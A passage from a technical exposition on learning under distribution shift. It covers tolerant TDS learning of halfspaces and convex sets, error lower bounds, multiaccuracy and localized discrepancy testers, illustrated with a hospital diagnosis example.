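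The construction moves the boundary outward and inward by a small distance ρ. Between the original and the moved boundaries, it replaces the jump in the label with a slope of about 1/ρ. This produces two continuous functions, one above the classifier and one below, which differ only near the boundary. A polynomial can approximate each of them closely inside a large ball. Outside the ball, this polynomial may cross the classifier, so the construction adds a second polynomial that is tiny well inside the ball and dominates the first one outside. The tails of D must fall faster than exponentially so that the large values outside the ball barely affect the average.

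For Gaussian data and m directions, the degree is of order σ²m³/ε⁴ for a mean gap of ε, and of order σ²m³/ν³ for a mean-square gap of ν, up to logarithmic factors. With the gap measure and the target error held constant, this gives the following improvements:

| Class, Gaussian data | New degree | Earlier degree |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Õ(ℓ³) | O(ℓ⁶) |
| Arbitrary functions of ℓ halfspaces | Õ(ℓ⁵) | exponential in ℓ |
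| Convex sets that depend on m directions | Õ(m⁵) | none |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree q in m directions | Õ(q⁶m⁵) | at least doubly exponential in q |

In the direct method, ν is proportional to ε. Substituting the new degrees gives a running time of d^Õ(ℓ³/ε³) for intersections of ℓ halfspaces, compared with the earlier d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²). The new bound grows more slowly with ℓ but faster as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is lower when ℓ³ exceeds 1/ε, which for ε = 0.01 means five or more halfspaces. For arbitrary functions of ten halfspaces and ε = 0.1, the exponent falls from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸.

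The same degrees work with Chow filtering, where the relevant quantity is the mean gap. For intersections, however, Chow filtering gives an exponent of about ℓ³/ε⁴, so the direct method has the faster running-time bound. Chow filtering has better constants in the error.

### Dropping the assumption on D

All these learners assume a specific training distribution or restrict its tails. Without any assumption on that distribution, a TDS learner for halfspaces, tolerant or not, would be as hard to build as a learner for DNF formulas. Klivans and colleagues prove this using their conversion from TDS to PQ learning and the equivalence of PQ learning and reliable learning. A reliable learner must keep false positives close to zero while missing few positive cases.

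Reliable learning is hard even for conjunctions, rules that require several conditions to hold at once, because a reliable learner for them could be used to learn DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions. Each conjunction, or term, in a DNF formula produces no false positives, and at least one of the formula's s terms covers at least 1/s of the positive cases. A reliable learner would therefore find a rule that covers nearly as many with almost no false positives. Boosting could then combine many such weak rules into an accurate rule for the whole formula.

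Halfspaces present the same difficulty because every conjunction is a halfspace. If findings are coded as +1 and −1, m findings are all positive exactly when their sum is at least m − 1. According to Klivans and colleagues, the problem remains hard even if no point lies close to the boundary.

The result rules out a learner that works for every D, but not one that works for a broad family of distributions. It also assumes the learner receives only random labeled examples. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces under arbitrary D if the learner can first query the labels of inputs it chooses.

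For a halfspace through the origin and inputs of length 1, the learner uses such queries to find a vector ŵ within γ/3 of the true vector w. Then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3, so the estimated label is correct whenever ŵ·x is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value. The learner keeps those points. If too few points are that far from the boundary, it first applies a linear transformation that moves a substantial share of the points away from the boundary. It repeats this on the remaining training points until only a fraction ε is left, and abstains on test points that no round covers.

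The conversion from PQ to TDS learning then gives a tolerant learner that needs no assumption on D. At the hospital, however, physicians would have to diagnose records that the algorithm makes up.

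## How much must the guaranteed error grow with the tolerated shift?

A tolerant learner for halfspaces cannot guarantee an error below θ, the tolerated shift. The following proof is not taken from a published source.

Suppose two functions f₁ and f₂ of the class agree almost everywhere under D but differ on some record x*. In the test set, a share 1 − θ of the patients come from D, and the rest all have the record x*. The distance from D is at most θ, so the learner must accept. If no training record distinguishes f₁ from f₂, the learner receives the same data whichever of them is the true rule. Its classifier gives x* a single label, which disagrees with either f₁ or f₂. If the function it disagrees with is the true rule, the test error is at least θ.

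The training sample might still reveal the true rule by luck. Let p be the probability under D that f₁ and f₂ differ, and let m be the number of training records. The sample contains a distinguishing record with probability at most mp. To guarantee an error below θ with failure probability δ, the learner would have to label x* correctly with probability at least 1 − δ under each rule. This is possible only if 2(1 − δ) ≤ 1 + mp, so

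δ ≥ (1 − mp)/2.

For the halfspaces sign(x₁ − 10) and sign(−x₁ − 10), p is about 10⁻²³. Even with a trillion training records, a learner whose guaranteed error is below θ fails almost half the time.

The record x* can be an ordinary one. Two halfspaces through the origin whose directions differ by an angle φ disagree on a fraction φ/π of Gaussian records. With a billion training records and φ/π = 10⁻¹², mp is 0.001, and x* can be a typical record that lies between the two boundaries. Better outlier detection therefore cannot remove the θ.

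The argument fails if the training data determine the true rule. With 10 yes/no findings there are 1,024 possible records, and about 12,000 uniformly drawn training patients include all of them with 99% probability. If the labels are realizable, the learner can then accept every test set and make no errors. With 100 findings, no realistic training set can determine the rule. For example, "ill only when all findings are positive" and "never ill" are both halfspaces, and they differ on one record in 2¹⁰⁰, which the training data will almost certainly not include.

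The proof also assumes that the classifier is a fixed function, as in Goel and colleagues' definition. A classifier that flips a fresh coin for each patient with record x* misdiagnoses half of them on average, so these patients contribute θ/2 to its expected error under either rule. A learner could label all discarded patients this way and lower its guaranteed error for realizable labels from θ + ε to about θ/2 + ε. But if the original classifier was right about most of the discarded patients, the coin flips would make the actual diagnoses much less accurate.

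### One θ or two

For realizable halfspaces with Gaussian training data, the error guarantee of θ + ε matches the lower bound up to ε. With arbitrary labels, the direct method guarantees an error of at most O(λ) + 2θ + ε. The extra θ covers local patients whom the selector discards along with the outsiders, because the proof counts every discarded patient as misdiagnosed.

The extra θ is unnecessary for test sets within distance θ. With realizable labels, the fitted classifier errs on at most a share ε of D, so it errs on at most θ + ε of such a test set. However, the learner is not given the distance, and it also accepts some test sets farther away. For those, the proof shows only that the discarded share is at most about 2θ.

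A similar bound appears in tolerant testable learning, where the learner receives labeled data from the shifted distribution itself. Goel and colleagues guarantee an error of opt + 2θ + ε, where opt is the smallest error in the class. The lower-bound argument doesn't apply to this model, because the labels of patients with record x* reveal the true rule. With enough labeled data and unlimited time, a learner could reach opt + ε on any distribution by picking the halfspace with the fewest errors. The 2θ therefore comes from requiring an efficient algorithm, whereas in TDS learning at least θ of the error is due to the missing test labels.

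### Trading shift against label errors

The direct method uses outlier removal with α = 1. A smaller α makes the selector discard fewer local patients but lets mean squares on the kept points grow more. If the earlier soundness calculation is repeated with a general α, the guaranteed error becomes

λ_test + (12,800/α)·λ_train + (1 + α)·θ + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of the function that defines λ. This formula follows from the theorem and proof of Goel and colleagues, who do not state it for general α.

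The table shows the sum of the two terms that depend on α, for θ = 2%.

| Wrong training labels (λ_train) | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2.2% | 2.02% |
| One in 10 million | 4.1% | 3.5% | 14.8% |
| One in 100,000 | 16.8% | above 100% | above 100% |

If one function of the class labels all training patients correctly, the guaranteed error can come as close to λ_test + θ as the user likes. For the earlier halfspace, which is right about every local patient and wrong about 0.5% of the new ones, the guarantee with ε = 1% falls from 5.5% at α = 1 to 3.7% at α = 0.1.

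The improvement increases the running time. To keep the last term at ε, the mean square ν of the gap between the sandwiching polynomials must shrink in proportion to α. For halfspaces, the known degree grows as 1/ν², so setting α = 0.1 multiplies the exponent of the running time by about 100.

When λ_train is positive, the best choice is α = √(12,800·λ_train/θ), provided this is at most 1. The two terms then sum to θ + 2√(12,800·λ_train·θ). However, λ_train is unknown. The learner can estimate opt, the smallest training error in the class, but the function that does best on training and test together may have a larger training error. The user must therefore guess how clean the labels are in order to choose α.

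Iterative Chow filtering achieves the same tradeoff with much smaller constants. Setting its factor R to 1 + 1/α also gives (1 + α)·θ, but multiplies λ_train + opt by only R.

### How many wrong labels the guarantee allows

Outlier removal contributes a factor of 200 to the 12,800, and the way the soundness proof bounds squared differences contributes the remaining factor of 64. Goel and colleagues write only O(λ), so the 12,800 reflects how they organize the proof rather than a limit of the method.

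An informative bound should be below 50%, the error of a coin flip on any test set. With θ = 2%, ε = 1% and λ_test = 0, this limit leaves 45% for the term with λ_train. The table compares the published steps with two tighter calculations for α = 1.

| Calculation | Factor on λ_train | Largest informative λ_train |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the published proof | 12,800 | 0.0035%, or one label in 28,000 |
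| Root mean squares instead of doubled squares, for very small ν | 800 | 0.056%, or one in 1,800 |
| The same, with the removal loop's actual stopping value | 220 | 0.20%, or one in 490 |

The last row relies on the loop stopping only when mean squares have grown by a factor of at most about 55, apart from sampling error. Even then, the guarantee gives no useful bound on the error if 1% of the training labels disagree with the best halfspace, which could easily happen with medical diagnoses.

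Without tolerance, the moment-matching learner of Klivans and colleagues has an error bound of 32λ + ε, so tolerance increases the published constant by a factor of 400. Chow filtering with R = 2 avoids most of this increase. Since opt is at most λ_train, the label errors in training contribute at most 4·λ_train to its bound.

### Reading the bound off the discarded share

The user doesn't have to choose θ in advance. Neither outlier removal nor the polynomial fit takes θ as input. The direct method uses θ only at the end, when it compares the discarded share q with a threshold. A learner can skip this comparison and report both its classifier and q for every test set.

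With realizable labels, the test error is at most q + ε, as in the earlier example where the selector discarded 7% of the records. If the true distance between D and D' is t, then q is at most 2t plus a small margin, so the reported bound is never much worse than the 2t + ε that the hospital would get if it knew t and set θ = t. All these statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the hospital can look at q before deciding how much error to accept.

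The reported bound can also be far better than the distance suggests. Some of the earlier test sets show this, with ε = 1%:

| Test set | Distance from D | Discarded share | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record in a thousand has a misplaced decimal point | 0.1% | little more than 0.1% | about 1.1% |
| Clinic that sees only half of the training population | 50% | almost none | about 1% |
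| All patients have x₁ = 11 | almost 100% | all | no information |

The hospital has to estimate q from a sample. With 10,000 fresh test records, it must add about 1.5 percentage points to the bound for 99% confidence.

With arbitrary labels, q covers only part of the error. The full bound also contains λ_test and a multiple of λ_train, and unlabeled test records contain no information about λ_test. The new patients' diagnoses may therefore follow a different standard even when the discarded share is small.

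### Why the bound must include λ

Klivans and colleagues prove that, for any η between 0 and 1/2 and any ε below η/2, no learner with a failure probability below 1/3 can guarantee an error of λ(1 − 2η) + ε. The factor on λ must therefore be at least 1. In their construction, D' equals D and all test labels are reversed, so λ = 1. This case alone doesn't rule out a guarantee of λ², because λ² also equals 1 when λ = 1.

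Reversing fewer labels also excludes it, and the argument can include the tolerated shift. The following version is not from a published source. It uses the test set from the lower bound on θ, in which a share θ of the patients have the record x*. A group A of local patients makes up a share s of the test set, and the test labels in A either follow the true rule or are all reversed.

If the labels of A are reversed, then λ = s, for the same reason that reversing all labels gives λ = 1. Otherwise, λ = 0.

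Suppose the learner promises an error of at most θ + ε when λ = 0. For either f₁ or f₂, its classifier is wrong about x*, which already uses up θ. It can then disagree with the true rule on at most a share ε of the other patients. The learner sees no test labels, so it outputs the same classifier when the labels of A are reversed. That classifier is now wrong about x* and about nearly all of A, so its error is at least

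θ + λ − ε.

This holds for every λ up to 1 − θ and for any learner whose failure probability is below about 1/4. For example, if θ = 2% and λ = 5%, a learner that guarantees error of at most 2% + ε for realizable labels cannot guarantee error below 7% − ε here.

A learner with unlimited running time comes close to this limit. It fits a classifier h to the training data and accepts if, for every f in the class, h and f disagree at most θ more often under D' than under D, up to a small margin. When the distance is at most θ, no probability changes by more than θ, so the learner accepts all such test sets. Its error is at most λ + opt + θ + ε, by a standard bound that Stavropoulos restates. In the construction above, the training labels are realizable, so opt = 0 and the two bounds agree up to ε. The factor of 2 on θ and the large factor on λ_train are therefore both avoidable in principle,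 although the known ways to compute such increases in disagreement take exponential time.

All these lower bounds apply when the diagnoses can change arbitrarily between training and test. If each record's probability of illness stays the same, labels cannot be reversed. A classifier with training error opt + ε then has error at most opt + θ + ε on every test set within distance θ, so the bound does not need λ. But the hospital cannot verify this assumption without test labels.

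### Multiaccuracy as an alternative benchmark

Since λ depends on unseen labels, Stavropoulos proposes to judge a learner by a quantity that does not. He calls it the shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h:

SMAE(h) = max over f in the class of [P_test(h ≠ f) − P_train(y ≠ f)].

The first term is how often h and f disagree on the test inputs, and the second is the training error of f. If SMAE(h) is at most ε, then for every f in the class, the disagreement rate exceeds f's training error by at most ε.

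This quantity is connected to the test error through the function f that defines λ. If h misdiagnoses a test patient, then either f is wrong too or h and f disagree. The first event has probability λ_test, and the second has probability at most λ_train + SMAE(h). So

test error of h ≤ λ + SMAE(h).

Stavropoulos also proves that SMAE(h) equals the largest possible difference between the test error and λ over all labelings of the test inputs. So SMAE(h) is at most ε exactly when the test error is at most λ + ε for every labeling. The new benchmark removes λ from the condition the learner must meet, but the test error can still be as large as λ.

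The extra opt in the usual guarantee of λ + opt + ε does disappear. An example, not from a published source, shows how. All patients have the same record, 70% of them are ill in training, and the class contains only "always ill" and "always healthy". The classifier with the lowest training error is "always ill", so opt = 30%. If all test patients are healthy, "always healthy" has a training error of 70% and a test error of 0%, so λ = 70%. "Always ill" then has a test error of 100%, which equals λ + opt. A classifier that says "ill" with probability 70%, independently for each patient, has a test error of 70%, which equals λ.

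The random classifier protects against the worst test labels, but it does worse than "always ill" if nothing changes. If 70% of the test patients are ill, it misdiagnoses 42% of all test patients, while "always ill" misdiagnoses 30%.

Without any shift, λ is 2·opt, so the bound improves from 3·opt + ε to 2·opt + ε, which is still twice the error of ordinary agnostic learning. For classes that contain the negation of each member, Stavropoulos removes this factor of two with a reduction taken from earlier work by Casacuberta and co-authors. The reduction converts any learner with an SMAE of at most ε without shift into an ordinary agnostic learner with error opt + O(√ε).

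The reduction also transfers hardness results. Statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, need time d^Ω(1/ε²) to learn halfspaces agnostically under a Gaussian. Replacing ε by √ε gives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for TDS learning with the new benchmark, while the best upper bound is d^Õ(1/ε²). This argument did not work under the older definition, because a guarantee of 3·opt + ε may be much easier to reach than opt + ε. Learners with error (1 + μ)·opt + ε run in polynomial time for every constant μ > 0.

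Stavropoulos's definition requires acceptance only when D' = D, so a learner can satisfy it without being tolerant. A tolerant version would have to allow an SMAE of about θ. If h has an SMAE of at most ε without shift, its SMAE on a test set within distance θ is at most θ + ε, because no probability of disagreement changes by more than θ. The test error is then at most λ + θ + ε. An efficient learner would also need a test that accepts all these test sets and rejects those with a much larger SMAE. Chow filtering is a candidate for this test. If it also works for random classifiers, using a multiaccurate h would remove opt from its bound and leave λ_test + R·λ_train + R·θ/(R − 1) + ε.

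## Is localized discrepancy a better distance to tolerate?

A shift can be large in total variation distance and still do the classifier no harm. Suppose a second clinic measures with a device that adds 3 to every patient's second measurement, while the classifier uses only the first. Researchers in domain adaptation usually measure shift by a distance that ignores such changes unless they affect how often two classifiers disagree. For a class C, the discrepancy between D and D' is

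disc(D, D') = max over f₁, f₂ in C of |P_D(f₁ ≠ f₂) − P_D'(f₁ ≠ f₂)|.

This is called the global discrepancy because the maximum is over all pairs of classifiers in the class. It never exceeds the total variation distance, which bounds the difference in probability on every set, including the set of points where two classifiers disagree.

The global discrepancy is hard to compute. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) give what they describe as the first hardness result for it. Given two finite sets of points, it is NP-hard to decide whether the discrepancy over halfspaces is at least 1 − ε or at most ε, for any constant ε > 0. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given a set of points labeled +1 or −1, about half of each, the problem is to decide whether some halfspace labels nearly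 all the points correctly or no sign of a degree-2 polynomial does noticeably better than guessing.

The proof treats the positive points as one distribution and the negative points as the other. If a halfspace h labels nearly all points correctly, it disagrees with the constant classifier −1 on nearly all positive points and almost no negative ones, so the discrepancy is close to 1. Now suppose two halfspaces f₁ and f₂ disagree much more often on one set than on the other. Their product f₁·f₂ is the sign of a degree-2 polynomial, and either it or its negation labels the points noticeably better than guessing. So if no sign of a degree-2 polynomial labels the points noticeably better than guessing, the discrepancy must be small.

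This result concerns arbitrary pairs of distributions. It doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm for the case where D is Gaussian.

### Fixing one of the two classifiers

Once training is over, only disagreements with the learner's own classifier h matter, and only for rules that could still be the true one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore choose a neighborhood N(h), a set of functions in the class that depends on h, and define the localized discrepancy

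disc_h,N(D, D') = max over f in N(h) of [P_D'(h ≠ f) − P_D(h ≠ f)].

Localized discrepancy omits the absolute value because a drop in disagreement from training to test does no harm. If the labels are realizable and the true rule lies in N(h), the test error of h is at most its training error plus the localized discrepancy. A small neighborhood makes the discrepancy easier to test, but the learner then has to determine the true rule more precisely.

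If N(h) is the whole class, the learner with unlimited running time checks this localized discrepancy. It also gives a bound on Stavropoulos's shift multiaccuracy error (SMAE). For every f, P_D(h ≠ f) is at most the training error of h plus the training error of f, so SMAE(h) is at most the training error of h plus the localized discrepancy.

If the total variation distance is at most θ, then the localized discrepancy is also at most θ, again because the points where h and f disagree form a set.

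The converse fails, and the clinic with the different device is a counterexample. In this example, D consists of two independent standard Gaussian measurements, h(x) = sign(x₁), and D' is D with 3 added to x₂. The calculation is not from a published source.

| Distance between D and D' | Value |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.87 |
| Global discrepancy over all halfspaces | 0.87 |
| Localized discrepancy, N(h) = all halfspaces | at least 0.23 |
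| Localized discrepancy, N(h) = rotations of h by up to 0.01 radian | 0.009 |

The set x₂ ≥ 1.5 has probability 6.7% under D and 93.3% under D', and the difference is the total variation distance. The halfspace sign(x₂ − 1.5) and the constant −1 disagree exactly on this set, so the global discrepancy is just as large. The third value comes from sign(x₁ − x₂), which disagrees with h on 25% of D and about 48% of D'.

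For the last row, a halfspace rotated by 0.01 radian disagrees with h on 0.01/π, or about 0.3%, of D. Under D', x₂ is about 3, so the two boundaries are about 0.03 apart where the patients are. The density of x₁ near zero is 0.4, so the halfspaces disagree on about 1.2% of D', which is 0.9 percentage points more than on D. If training has determined the true rule to within 0.01 radian, h misclassifies at most 1.2% of the clinic's patients.

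### Why nobody simply replaces one distance with the other

A learner that must accept whenever the localized discrepancy is at most θ would also be tolerant in the usual sense. The bound on the test error above shows that its guaranteed error would not have to be larger. Localized discrepancy is therefore the better distance when running time is unlimited, since the learner accepts more test sets with essentially the same error guarantee.

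One drawback of localized discrepancy is that the condition for acceptance depends on h, the classifier that training produces. The hospital therefore can't say before training which populations the learner must accept, as it could with total variation distance.

The more serious obstacle is running time. The first half of the hardness proof compares a halfspace with the constant −1. If h is that constant and N(h) contains all halfspaces, the same construction makes the localized discrepancy close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second. So telling a small localized discrepancy from a large one is also NP-hard for arbitrary pairs of distributions, although the paper does not state this.

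Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid the difficulty by weakening the acceptance requirement. Their testers must reject if the localized discrepancy is above ε, but they only have to accept if D' belongs to a specified set of distributions. They may reject a D' outside that set even if its localized discrepancy is zero. Each condition holds with probability at least 3/4, and a majority vote over repeated runs can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1.

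### Chow matching

The tester for classes with L1-sandwiching polynomials uses the whole class as N(h). For every monomial of degree at most k, it averages both the monomial and its product with h(x) over the test inputs. It rejects if any of these averages differs from the corresponding expectation under D by Δ or more, where Δ = ε/(B·d^(2k)) and B bounds the polynomials' coefficients.

These averages are enough because disagreement is a linear function of a correlation. For labels ±1,

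P(h ≠ f) = (1 − E[h·f])/2.

A correlation of 0.9, for example, means that h and f disagree on 5% of the points. Since f lies between p_down and p_up,

E[h·f] ≥ E[h·p_up] − E[p_up − p_down].

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the averages the tester compared, so it is nearly the same on the test inputs as under D. Under D, the last term is small, and E[h·p_up] is close to E[h·f]. The correlation between h and f is therefore at most slightly lower on the test inputs than under D, for every f in the class. With a suitable training algorithm, the resulting TDS learner has error at most λ + opt + ε.

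The tester is only required to accept D itself. With 10 yes/no findings, k = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, its threshold is 10⁻⁵. Apart from sampling error, it accepts any shift of up to half that threshold, or five records in a million. The threshold is far better than the 10⁻¹¹ of moment matching, but still of little practical use. For Gaussian data the tester tolerates no shift at all, because it also compares plain moments.

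The training algorithm can be any method that outputs a classifier with low training error. The other two testers place stronger requirements on training, which allows them to accept more test distributions.

### Grid checks for convex sets

Any TDS learner for convex sets in d dimensions needs time exponential in d, even with realizable labels. But if the convex set depends on only m directions, training can approximately identify them, and the tester can examine the m-dimensional space they span.

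Here N(h) contains the functions whose directions are close to those of h and that rarely disagree with h under the Gaussian D. The tester makes three checks on the test inputs:

1. It rejects if the mean square in any direction is above a fixed limit.
2. It rejects if too many inputs lie outside a large cube in the m-dimensional space that h uses.
3. It divides the cube into small cells and rejects if any cell holds more than a fixed multiple of its Gaussian probability.

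Replacing the directions of a function f in N(h) with those of h changes its label only at inputs far from the origin or close to the boundary of f. The first check limits the share of distant inputs. The modified function and h both depend only on the point's position in the m-dimensional space, and the third check limits how many test inputs fall where they disagree. Cells entirely inside the disagreement region contain few test inputs because they have little Gaussian probability. The cells that a boundary crosses also have little Gaussian probability in total, because the boundary of a convex set is smooth in the earlier sense.

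The multiple in the third check determines which distributions the tester must accept. If the multiple is small, the tester only has to accept D. With a larger multiple, the tester must accept every distribution whose fourth moments are at most a constant C in every direction and whose density on every m-dimensional subspace is at most C^(m²). Such distributions can have several peaks and heavy tails.

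A universal TDS learner must accept every D' in a broad class of this kind. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the class includes distributions for which no efficient agnostic learner is known, even without shift. But the labels here are realizable, and the learner finds the rule on Gaussian data before it sees the test inputs.

The grid tester is not tolerant in total variation distance. The first check rejects some test sets with very few extreme records, and the third can reject test sets with no extreme values at all. The constants in the proof work out to a limit of about ε/10 of the test set in any single cell. If a device failure gives a share ε of the new patients the same default record, the tester therefore rejects, although this shift can raise the classifier's error by at most ε.

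### Boundary mass for intersections of halfspaces

Suppose a rule flags a patient only if each of ℓ risk scores reaches its cut-off. This rule is an intersection of ℓ halfspaces, and for such rules a simpler test is enough. N(h) now contains every rule of this form that disagrees with h on at most a tiny share γ of the Gaussian training population. The tester makes two checks:

1. It rejects if the mean square of the test inputs in any direction exceeds 2μ, where μ is the allowed fourth moment.
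2. For each of the ℓ hyperplanes that bound h, it rejects if more than a share 3Cρ of the test inputs lie within distance ρ of the hyperplane. Here C is the largest density allowed in any one direction.

The proof relies on a geometric property of convex sets. Assume both labels of the true rule f have substantial probability under D. Then, for every point x not too far from the origin, a certain fraction of the nearby points have the same label as x.

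Suppose that h and f disagree at x, and that x is farther than ρ from the boundary of h. Then h gives all points within ρ of x the same label, but f gives a fraction of them the opposite label. The two rules therefore disagree on a small region with positive Gaussian probability, which is a contradiction if γ is below that probability. So h and f can only disagree close to the boundary of h or far from the origin. This holds for every point, so it doesn't matter how D' distributes its mass.

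The tester must accept every D' with fourth moments at most μ in every direction and one-dimensional densities at most C. It runs in time polynomial in d, ℓ and 1/ε, but training is far more demanding. For a single halfspace, μ = 3 (the Gaussian value) and ε = 0.1, the proof needs the property above to hold out to a distance of at least √120 from the origin. The classifier must then disagree with the true rule on less than e^(−240), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁴, of the training population. Measuring a disagreement region is far less demanding for a single halfspace, but the calculation still shows that a polynomial-time test can depend on a training guarantee nobody could obtain in practice.

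The faster test also tolerates fewer wrong labels. To keep the error of order ε with ℓ halfspaces, the joint error λ can be at most about exp(−ℓ/ε), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For ℓ = 3 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 10⁻¹³. Chow matching allows λ to be of order ε.

The table lists training and testing times separately because different parties may do the training and the testing. "Poly" means a polynomial in the quantities in brackets. For the convex sets and intersections, ε is also the minimum probability of each label under D.

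| Tester | Must accept | Training time | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow matching, degree k | D only | poly(d^k, 1/ε) | poly(d^k, 1/ε) |
| Grid checks, m directions | D only | poly(d)·2^poly(m/ε) | poly(d)·(m/ε)^O(m) |
| Grid checks, m directions | broad class | poly(d)·exp(2^O(m²/ε)) | poly(d)·m^O(m³/ε²) |
| Boundary mass, ℓ halfspaces | D only | poly(d)·(ℓ/ε)^O(ℓ³) | (dℓ)^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Boundary mass, ℓ halfspaces | broad class | poly(d)·exp(O(ℓ⁵/ε)) | poly(d, ℓ, 1/ε) |

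In the third row, the published training time has a minus sign before O(m²/ε), which is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper says the universal version takes exponentially longer to train. In the fourth row, the tester compares moments of degree about log(1/ε) instead of checking only mean squares. This makes training faster, but the tester is then required to accept only the Gaussian.

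### Making the boundary test tolerant

The boundary tester also rejects some small shifts. To guarantee an error of ε, the limits for the ℓ hyperplanes must add up to at most ε. The tester rejects if an extra share ε of the patients lies exactly on one hyperplane.

Outlier removal at degree 1 can repair both checks. The following construction is not from a published source, although Goel and colleagues expected their techniques to give tolerant versions of earlier learners for intersections of halfspaces. They left those versions out to keep the exposition simple.

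Let A be the set of points that the selector g discards or that lie within ρ of one of the hyperplanes. The selector discards at most α·d_TV(D, D') of D, up to a small margin, and the points close to the hyperplanes have small Gaussian probability. If the distance between D and D' is at most θ, then

P_D'(A) ≤ P_D(A) + θ ≤ (1 + α)·θ + a small margin.

The learner estimates the share of test inputs in A and rejects if it is noticeably above this bound. Outside A, the classifier can be wrong only far from the origin. The kept points have a mean square of at most 200/α in every direction, and the disagreements depend on at most 2ℓ directions. By Markov's inequality, the share of kept points beyond distance R in these directions is at most 400ℓ/(αR²), which is small for large R.

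The tolerant learner has error at most (1 + α)·θ + ε, and the test still takes polynomial time. The larger R makes training even slower, and completeness now covers distributions close to D instead of the broad class.

### Close to D, bounded density ratio, or a broad class

The tolerant and universal definitions prevent different kinds of needless rejection. A further condition bounds the density ratio by r, so no set can be more than r times as likely under D' as under D.

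Goel and colleagues show that outlier removal handles this case too. Let σ be a number above α/2, and let D'' be any distribution under which no set is more than 1/σ times as likely as under D. The selector then satisfies

P_D(g = 0) ≤ (α/σ)·d_TV(D'', D') + ε/2.

This bounds the discarded share of D, whereas the learner observes the discarded share of D'. Let t be the distance between D'' and D'. Going from D' to D'' adds at most t, and going from D'' to D multiplies the share by at most 1/σ. So

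P_D'(g = 0) ≤ t + (1/σ)·P_D(g = 0) ≤ (1 + α/σ²)·t + ε/(2σ).

If D'' = D, then σ = 1 and the bound reduces to the earlier one. If D' itself has a density ratio of at most 1/σ, we can take D'' = D', so t = 0 and the selector discards at most ε/(2σ) of the test set.

The condition σ > α/2 keeps the density ratio below 2/α. Allowing a ratio of 30 therefore requires α below about 0.067, which has the usual drawbacks of a small α.

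The table compares three learners on four test sets. The tolerant learner has θ = 0.02, the second learner must accept density ratios up to 30, and the universal learner must accept fourth moments up to 150 and one-dimensional densities up to 3. D is Gaussian, and the true rule is a halfspace close to sign(x₁).

| Test set | Within θ of D | Bounded density ratio | Broad class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record in a thousand has x₁ = 1,000 | must accept | may reject | may reject |
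| Clinic that sees only patients with x₁ between −0.05 and 0.05 | may reject | must accept | may reject |
| Device that adds 3 to x₂ | may reject | may reject | must accept |
| Clinic that sees only patients with x₁ ≥ 0 | may reject | must accept | must accept |

In the first row, the mean square of x₁ is about 1,001, so the universal learner, whose limit is 300, rejects. The clinic in the second row sees only borderline cases, which make up 4% of the training population. The density ratio is about 25, but the density of x₁ rises to 10. For the device in the third row, the density ratio grows without bound as x₂ increases, but the largest fourth moment is 3⁴ + 6·3² + 3 = 138.

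For the device, the tolerant learner can indeed reject. If outlier removal runs at degree 2 with α = 1, the worst polynomial has a mean square of about 70 on the test inputs, above the stopping value of 50, so the procedure discards about 94% of the patients. Yet the localized discrepancy over the narrow neighborhood is only 0.009.

The second row depends on the constants. If D is Gaussian, any D' with a density ratio of at most r has fourth moments of at most 3r and one-dimensional densities of at most 0.4r. A universal learner with large enough constants therefore also accepts every such D'. But universal learners exist only for a few classes, with labels that are realizable or very nearly so, while outlier removal covers many more classes and allows arbitrary labels.

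### Accepting everything close to a broad class

A realistic test set may combine a large but harmless shift with a few bad records. For example, a clinic may see only half of the training population, and 2% of its patients may come from elsewhere. The distribution of its patients is then at a distance of about 1/2 from D, and its density ratio may be unbounded, so neither tolerance nor a bounded density ratio alone guarantees acceptance.

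The bound on the discarded share of D' covers this combination. Let D'' be the clinic's population without the outsiders, so that σ = 1/2 and t is at most 0.02. With α = 0.1, the selector discards at most 1.4 · 2% + ε, or 2.8% + ε, of the test set. A learner whose threshold is slightly above this accepts the clinic's test set. More generally, it accepts every distribution within 0.02 of one whose density ratio to D is at most 2. This bound is only slightly higher than the one for distributions close to D itself, which is 2.2% + ε/2.

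The same approach fails for the universal learners' broader class. Suppose the hospital records 100 measurements, the device adds 3 to x₂, and one record in a thousand has x₂ = 1,000. This test set is within 0.001 of a member of the broader class. Without the extreme records, outlier removal at degree 1 with α = 1 would keep the patients with the shifted measurement, because no mean square would exceed about 11. With them, the mean square of x₂ is about 1,010, so the procedure searches for a threshold. The shift has given almost all patients values of x₂ that are rare under D, and the procedure discards about 90% of them along with the extreme records. Because it compares the test inputs with D, it can't distinguish a benign shift in every patient's measurement from a few outliers.

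In the 2024 theorems of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the tester must accept members of the broad class but need not accept distributions close to them. Goel and colleagues prove tolerance in total variation distance, as do Chandrasekaran and colleagues in their 2026 work on iterative Chow filtering, but neither proves it for distributions close to this class. Other recent work may have closed this gap.

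None of these papers gives an efficient tester that is guaranteed to accept whenever the localized discrepancy is at most some θ above zero. The disagreement-region test doesn't do this even for a halfspace through the origin, because it counts every point on which any plausible rule disagrees with h, whereas localized discrepancy measures disagreement one rule at a time. With 100 measurements per record, a test population can lie entirely inside the region although each plausible rule disagrees with h on less than 10⁻³⁰ of it. This happens, for instance, if every record x satisfies ŵ·x = 0.9·ε'·‖x‖ and the part of x orthogonal to ŵ points in a random direction. Each rule then disagrees with h only on records that point almost exactly along the direction in which that rule is rotated from h. The region test rejects this population, but a learner that tolerated localized discrepancy would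 have to accept it.
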